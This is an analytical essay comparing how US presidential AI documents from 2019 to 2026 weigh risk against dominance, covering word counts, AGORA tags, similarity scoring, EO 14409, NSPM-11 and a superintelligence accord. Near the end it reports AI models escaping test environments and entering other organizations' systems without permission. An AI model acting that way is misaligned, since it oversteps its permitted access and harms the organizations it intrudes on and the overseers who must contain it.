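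In NSM-25, "risk" sometimes means the risk of falling behind. One of the four uses in the table is Biden's warning that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Later in the memo, he wrote that the country's competitive edge "will be at risk" without government help, and asked for an assessment of "possible risks to that position". Anyone relying on a word count would take these passages as evidence of caution, though Biden was arguing for moving faster.

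The three uses in the Action Plan's column are no better evidence of concern about catastrophe. One is in the title of a government framework that the plan recommends revising, another is about a lack of standards that slows the adoption of AI, and the third is about workers who may lose their jobs. The one use of "race" appears in a complaint that other countries have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data.

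Word counts can also miss a subject that a document covers. The count for "risk" is zero in both Trump's 2019 order and his January 2025 order, but only the 2019 order includes safe testing and civil liberties in its policy.

### Tags in the AGORA archive

AGORA, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, avoids some of these problems because its editors tag each document by theme, regardless of its wording. They gave eight risk-factor tags to Trump's 2019 order and nine each to the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) and the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

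By this measure, Trump's first order and Biden's two main documents are almost the same, because a tag records only that a theme is present. A clause directing agencies to protect privacy when they release data can get the same tag as a whole section on privacy with a dozen deadlines. The tags can show that officials in 2019 already had a range of harms in mind, but not how much any of them mattered.

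The number of governance strategy tags varies more, from six for the 2019 order to 22 for Biden's 2023 order and 25 for NSM-25. These counts fit the impression that Biden's documents did more. Length may explain part of the difference, because longer documents have room for more strategies, but it can't explain all of it, since NSM-25 has more of these tags than the 2023 order and is only about half as long.

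AGORA's entry for the Action Plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists 14 governance strategies but no risk factors, even though the plan has a section on preventing people from making pathogens with AI. The drop from eight kinds of risk in the tags for Trump's 2019 document to none in 2025 is more likely the result of incomplete tagging than of Trump no longer paying attention to risk. Validation by a second editor would catch such a gap, but AGORA notes on all four entries that this has not yet happened.

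### Scoring documents by similarity of meaning

Carvão and colleagues tried to measure emphasis as well as presence. They chose five policy goals: safety and security, national security, industrial policy, civil and human rights, and antitrust. They divided these into 31 criteria with different weights. Testing, for example, makes up 25 percent of the safety score and protection for whistleblowers 10 percent. They interviewed 24 experts about the scheme and scored 91 policies, treating each section of the Action Plan as a separate policy. The scoring has four steps:

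1. Software cuts each policy into overlapping pieces of 200 words.
2. An AI model turns each piece, and the definition of each criterion, into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software compares each piece with each criterion by cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point the same way. It keeps the score of the best-matching piece.
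4. It combines the criteria into a weighted average for each goal, on a scale from 0 to 100.

For Biden's January 2025 order on data centers, the industrial policy score works out like this:

| Criterion | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 56.39 | 25% | 14.10 |
| Research and investment | 58.41 | 20% | 11.68 |
| Manufacturing and supply chains | 60.43 | 20% | 12.09 |
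| Computing infrastructure | 64.33 | 15% | 9.65 |
| Energy | 67.35 | 10% | 6.74 |
| Global competitiveness | 54.55 | 10% | 5.46 |
| Total | | 100% | 59.7 |

The order's highest match is with energy, which fits its long provisions on clean power. The paper's discussion gives the energy score as 41.13, but this seems to be an error, because only the figure in the paper's table produces the published total.

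#### What the scores show

Carvão and colleagues classed seven sections of the Action Plan as safety and security, and all seven score higher on national security than on safety. Their averages, calculated from the published scores, are 56.1 for national security and 47.9 for safety. The other 13 policies in the same group, which include the European Union's AI Act and several bills in Congress, average 53.8 for national security and 55.2 for safety. Of the plan's 30 sections, 17 score highest on national security, 12 on industrial policy, one on antitrust and none on safety.

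This fits the wording of the plan, which mostly presents danger as coming from hackers, terrorists and foreign governments. It does not show that Trump's officials put dominance above risk, because none of the five goals corresponds to dominance. The national security score includes export controls and military uses of AI, but also protecting power grids and defending against cyberattacks, which are measures against misuse.

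The method also doesn't distinguish supporting something from opposing it, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge. The Action Plan's section on removing red tape scores highest on antitrust, probably because it discusses the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. But the section recommends reviewing the commission's cases and setting aside orders that burden AI. Biden's data center order scores 49.8 on safety, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws scores 49.3. Biden's order made companies on federal land cooperate with safety tests, while Trump's set up a process for challenging state laws, some of which require safety measures. Carvão and colleagues put Trump's order in their safety group, but AGORA's entry for it, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, lists strategies and no risk factors.

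Small differences between scores mean little, because even irrelevant texts score fairly high. The Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law, scores 36.5 for AI safety and security. California's SB 53 appears twice in the dataset, with safety scores of 43.9 and 55.3, possibly because the entries contain different parts of the law. That gap is larger than the one between Biden's data center order and the Trump order that replaced it, which scores 8.4 points lower, at 41.4. The lower score fits with Trump's removal of the testing condition, but without the order's text it would be weak evidence of that change.

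#### Comparison with chatbots

Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial chatbots to score several policies. For Trump's order on AI exports, their own method gave antitrust a score of 46, while the chatbots' scores ranged from 0 to 3.75. Carvão and colleagues conclude that chatbots tend to overlook a policy's secondary themes. The chatbots seem more accurate here, since the order is about selling American AI abroad and has little to do with breaking up monopolies.

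The chatbots were instructed to reserve a score of 100 for subjects that were a policy's central focus and had "enforceable mandates", so a high score depended partly on what a document required. This is closer to the operative ranking than similarity of meaning is. But the chatbots' scores differed considerably, ranging from 50 to 79 for safety in SB 53.

In a larger test, Carvão and colleagues classified 883 American policy documents from AGORA by their strongest goal, using their own method and two of the chatbots. The results were broadly similar for antitrust, industrial policy and civil rights. They differed mainly on whether a document belonged under safety or national security, the distinction that matters most for comparing Biden with Trump. The study gives no separate scores for Trump's 2019 order, Biden's 2023 order or NSM-25, so it can't be used to trace the change across the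 three presidential terms.

### Other comparisons

Most other quantitative studies cover different texts. Carvão and colleagues describe a study of 204 AI bills in Congress and another, by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, of 1,804 state and federal bills. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares American, European and Chinese texts by counting words and mapping which ones occur together. Its Chinese results show that frequency alone can be misleading. The word *anquan* occurs 196 times and the term for research and development only 27, but the latter does much more to link otherwise separate groups of words. The study translates *anquan* as "safety", though it can equally mean "security", so the choice of translation could determine whether China appears more concerned with accidents or with enemies.

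Siddiqui and colleagues used a more careful method in their comparison of the United States and China. They adapted AGORA's categories to code individual passages and allowed several codes per passage. Coders flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples from all the documents. These checks make coding more consistent, but an editor who can see the first coder's choice may be influenced by it, so independent coding is a stronger test.

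AI systems could make such work much cheaper. *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (2024) tested four systems on Biden's 2023 order. Six of the tasks required reading the whole order and extracting lists from it. Those systems are long out of date, so their scores no longer matter much, but the researchers took one precaution that is still useful. They rechecked their own answer when the systems agreed on a different one.

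No known study has had independent coders compare how the three presidential terms ranked risk against the American lead. Coders would need to record each instruction's subject, who has to obey it, whether it adds or removes a safeguard, and whether anyone can waive it. Biden's reporting duty and Trump's order to remove obstacles to dominance would then get opposite codes, even though both concern the same 2023 safety rules.

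## Changed preferences or a changed administration?

The break in January 2025 came mainly from the change of president, because AI itself barely changed between Biden's last order and Trump's first. Neither man shows much sign of having changed his own ranking of risk and dominance. In June 2026 Trump ordered a review process for models with dangerous hacking abilities, and new information about AI explains that step better than a change in his preferences does. His advisers and allies influenced how strict the review process was.

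### Four possible causes

The documents could have changed for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions:

| Cause | When the documents should change | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A new president with different preferences | At an inauguration, even if AI has not changed | Officials treat the same danger differently, in their orders as well as their wording |
| The same preferences with new information | After a new danger appears or a rival catches up, under any president | New measures match the danger that people have just discovered |
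| The same ranking in words chosen for a different audience | Whenever the intended readers change | The wording changes, but the requirements stay much the same |
| Different drafters or a different type of document | When advisers gain or lose influence, or when a plan replaces an order | Successive drafts differ, although the president and the facts are the same |

A single decision rarely shows whether preferences or information changed. Suppose a president decides how long to hold back a new model by a simple rule:

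> longest acceptable delay in days = weight given to safety × danger of the model

The acceptable delay rises from 3 days to 30 if the weight on safety stays at 3 and the danger rises from 1 to 10, or if the danger stays at 1 and the weight rises from 3 to 30. Someone who sees only the 30-day delay can't tell whether the president came to care more about safety or learned that the model was more dangerous. Telling which happened requires comparing two decisions in which either the danger or the decision-maker stayed the same.

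### Five comparisons

The documents offer four such pairs, and a draft that leaked in May 2026 adds a fifth.

| Comparison | What stayed much the same | What else changed | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump in 2019–20 and in 2025 | The president and his first aim | AI, staff, and a predecessor's AI policy to undo | Public trust and civil liberties left the policy's principles; tests for weapons knowledge came in | New information for the tests, politics or drafters for the rest |
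| Biden in October 2023 and in January 2025 | The president | AI, audience, subject | More competitive wording and more safety measures | New information and a different audience |
| Biden and Trump in January 2025 | AI and the type of document | President, staff, party | Orders to remove obstacles to dominance | A new president |
| Trump in 2025 and in June 2026 | The president and his stated aim | AI, some advisers, a dispute with Anthropic | A review process for models with hacking abilities | New information |
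| The draft of May 2026 and the order of June 2026 | President, AI, audience, type of document | Which advisers prevailed | Longest review cut from 90 days to 30 | Advisers |

Biden signed his data center order on 14 January 2025, and Trump signed EO 14179 nine days later. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's 2023 order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so no event in AI that January can explain the repeal.

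The 2025 inauguration replaced the president, his staff and the governing party at once, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered most. Trump's first term provides a little evidence, because he already put leadership first in 2019 and could have repealed Biden's order without having changed his mind. His tone was harsher in 2025 than in 2019, but he had no Democratic AI order to attack in his first term.

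Biden's documents used the word "risk" much less in 2024 than in 2023, even as he added safety tests. Because wording can change this much under one president, a similar drop between presidents would not be enough to show that their preferences differed.

Five comparisons are too few to separate four causes, which can be present or absent in 16 combinations. Trump's 2025 texts also appear in three of the five comparisons, so anything unusual about them would distort three results. The presidency has changed hands only once since OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the documents cannot show whether another Republican would have acted as Trump did in 2025, or what a Democrat would have done in 2026.

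### Claude Mythos and the postponed order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but limited access to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, because of the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that soon afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the chief executives of Wall Street firms.

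According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement was a major reason the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, told NOTUS that this was an "immense shift" in tone. In the spokesperson's view, the White House had spent the previous year rejecting the idea that safety was a concern at all.

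Mythos was probably not the only cause, because the politics had started to change before April. Klare quotes Brendan Steinhauser, the head of another AI safety group, who said in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". Steinhauser attributed the shift mainly to AI becoming more capable. This still suggests a response to new information, but information that built up gradually rather than arriving in a single shock.

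The White House planned for Trump to sign an order on 21 May and invited technology executives to watch. The draft, which Gizmodo obtained, would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before wider release. Trump cancelled the event at the last moment. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), he did so after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others. Sacks, who had already left his White House post, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", using a term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

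Trump said his reason was to protect the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune). He also worried that the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

He signed a revised version on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft, except that reviews could now last at most 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that longer reviews would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

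Mythos had not become any less dangerous in those 12 days. Under the formula above, if the danger stays the same and the acceptable delay falls by two thirds, so does the weight on safety. But Trump's own preferences may not have changed, since his staff had negotiated the 90 days and he may never have agreed with them.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that would strengthen national security and "our global AI dominance".

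The word "safety" never appears in the order, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk", although most of the text is about defending against a serious danger. Trump gave agencies new work without changing how he described his aims, as one would expect if he had learned something new but was still addressing the same supporters as in 2025.

Agencies had 30 days to improve the defenses of military and civilian government systems. The Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, also had to set up a clearinghouse where companies would voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Officials were to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate.

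The review of new models has four steps:

1. Officials use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on would count as one.
3. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
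4. The developer and the government choose partners who will get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen their own defenses.

Under the order, a company that planned to give a model to its partners on 1 September could let the government test it from 2 August, 30 days earlier. Under the May draft, the government could have started on 3 June. The introduction to the reactions from deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues places the 30 days before public release, but the order places them before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

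Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". By the conflict test, that ranks the lead above risk, since a developer can refuse the review and release its model anyway. But Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The ban may therefore reflect legal advice as much as preference.

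The order deals with only one type of misuse, hacking. It contains no tests for knowledge of biological weapons or for models that evade their operators. Officials who had become more worried about catastrophe in general would probably have included more risks, though the Commerce Department's testing center was already covering biological weapons. The focus on hacking fits a government reacting to what Mythos had just demonstrated.

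### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). In it he rescinded Biden's NSM-25, blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay".

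The memorandum does not contain the word "dominance", but the White House's public fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, has a section headed "Driving American AI dominance". The same officials issued both texts at the same time, so the difference in wording is most likely due to their different audiences.

NSPM-11 requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A system that resisted its operators would fail this requirement, and so would one that malfunctioned in a way nobody could fix. The requirement is closer to loss of control than anything in the Action Plan's list of dangers to test for, but it applies only to AI that these agencies use.

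The memorandum also restricts suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or significantly change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

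This clause followed the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also shows how priorities had changed since 2024. Under Biden's framework, an official needed a waiver to skip a safety test, whereas NSPM-11 requires an agency head to have one to keep a supplier that repeatedly defies the policy. Losing such a supplier could leave the military with a worse model, so by default the policy puts the government's authority over its suppliers ahead of having the best technology.

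### Caution or speed?

Commentators interpret the two directives in opposite ways. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". He points to the voluntary reviews and to NSPM-11's requirement for "rigorous" testing, which he considers a departure from earlier guidance. According to Small Wars Journal, speed now comes first, because the memorandum dropped the several layers of review that Biden required before a system goes into use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that most of NSPM-11 works against the rights it promises to respect.

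Much of this disagreement comes from different starting points. Klare compares the directives with Trump's 2025 texts, in which he called for less testing. Small Wars Journal and EPIC compare NSPM-11 with Biden's 2024 memorandum, in which he called for more. Both comparisons can be correct, because Trump became more cautious than he had been but remained less cautious than Biden about the government's own use of AI.

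EPIC's most serious point is that NSPM-11 does not replace Biden's framework of banned and high-impact uses. Trump rescinded NSM-25 together with its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the ban on removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons. Another rule or the new classified annex may still forbid removing them. But anyone who thinks Trump became more worried about catastrophe has to explain why he did not publicly keep a safeguard that was so easy to keep.

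The two experts in Nguyen and Horowitz take positions in between. Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, finds "more continuity than change" once he sets aside the White House's rhetoric, since both memoranda hold human commanders responsible. Nguyen thinks the administration requires both speed and safeguards and does not trade one for the other. Small Wars Journal also notices the assumption that the two are compatible but doubts it, because they have conflicted in the past. For example, an agency might test a system while its staff are already using it, which saves time but means they may discover a flaw during a real mission.

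The four tests give a mixed result:

| Test | EO 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Innovation and security together | A lasting advantage over adversaries |
| Ends and means | Cybersecurity serves both national security and dominance | Reliable systems protect troops and let them use AI with confidence |
| Orders | All eight tasks with deadlines concern cyber defense or the review of models | Five tasks mainly speed up adoption, five mainly concern rules, testing or security, and one is the classified annex |
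| Conflict | Reviews are voluntary and last no more than 30 days | Authority over suppliers comes before access to their models |

EO 14409 was the first of Trump's second-term AI orders to be mainly about a danger from AI. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as an attempt to reconcile his dislike of regulation with the recognition that the government could not ignore such serious risks. The order's directives are consistent with a president who still put dominance first but now saw a threat he could not leave to companies alone.

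### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The suspension also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes.

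Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that might let anyone use its hacking abilities. They had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

By the conflict test, this is the strongest evidence in the period that an administration would put preventing misuse ahead of keeping the American lead. Biden never withdrew an American model. The risk to American competitiveness was plain. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory.

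The government was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were acting out of concern for safety or a desire to crush a company they disliked.

OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department and was in no dispute comparable to Anthropic's. Yet on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, 12 days later. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain that delay, so concern about the models themselves probably played a part in both cases. But the government still treated the companies differently, giving Anthropic an order rather than a request. OpenAI may also have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

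In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and accuses the administration of secrecy and abuse of power. Yet he accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Coming from a critic, this concession is useful support for the view that policy follows what AI can do. Conner adds that the rules in Biden's 2023 order were small compared with what Trump had now assembled.

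### The hidden framework and the September accord

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework for reviews by the 1 August deadline. It then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports parts of the framework as described by people who had attended briefings. They said it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A model must also be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready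 for release, not early versions.

Leaving out open models is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because nobody could recall a model as good at hacking as Mythos once its weights were public. But the exclusion protects the Action Plan's aim of spreading American open models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

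By then AI systems had caused trouble of a different kind. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

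- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that receives all their reports.

The monitoring has to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model that does so on its own is an example of loss of control, which Trump's Action Plan had not described and his June order had not covered. Trump signed a text about this danger only after it had happened several times, while Biden had included it in his 2023 order based on a forecast. The two presidents may therefore differ more in how much proof they want before acting than in which dangers they would act on.

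The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. New information had lengthened the list of dangers, but the administration still preferred voluntary measures, as it had in 2025.

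On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He seems to have issued no further directive on AI by early December. The deadlines in NSPM-11 passed on 3 September and 3 October, but much of the work due then, including the annex and some of the testing methods, is classified or may never become public.

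### Advisers and party pressure

Sacks's part in EO 14409 is the best-documented case of an adviser changing one of these texts. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits him with the 30-day limit, the voluntary terms and the restriction to advanced models. Others had pushed for a mandatory system. According to Lennett, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

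If those officials had prevailed, Trump would have responded to the same danger by signing an order that required developers to submit their models, and many readers would have concluded that he had changed his mind about regulation. This is a reason not to treat every provision as his personal preference. But Axios also reports that Trump was not keen on the earlier draft, so Sacks was probably pushing him in a direction he already favored.

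Sacks did this from outside the White House, so a list of who held which post in June 2026 would give a poor idea of who shaped the order. The same may be true of earlier documents whose drafting history never leaked.

Free-market groups also opposed a stricter system. In May the James Madison Institute argued that companies were already giving models to the Commerce Department's testing center voluntarily, so the government needed no new power to review them. It predicted that any compulsory checkpoint would become "a tool of political power". The suspension of Fable a few weeks later gave that warning some support, although officials imposed it under an existing export law.

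Pressure from Trump's own party had worked in the other direction in December 2025, when he was preparing his order against state AI laws. After news reports revealed a first draft, many members of Congress objected, including Republicans, and the White House delayed and revised the order. Morrison Foerster notes that the final version, unlike the first draft, explicitly limits the federal law that Trump wanted Congress to pass to override state rules. Republican lawmakers thus probably helped to preserve some state regulation of AI, while technology executives helped to shorten the federal review of new models six months later.
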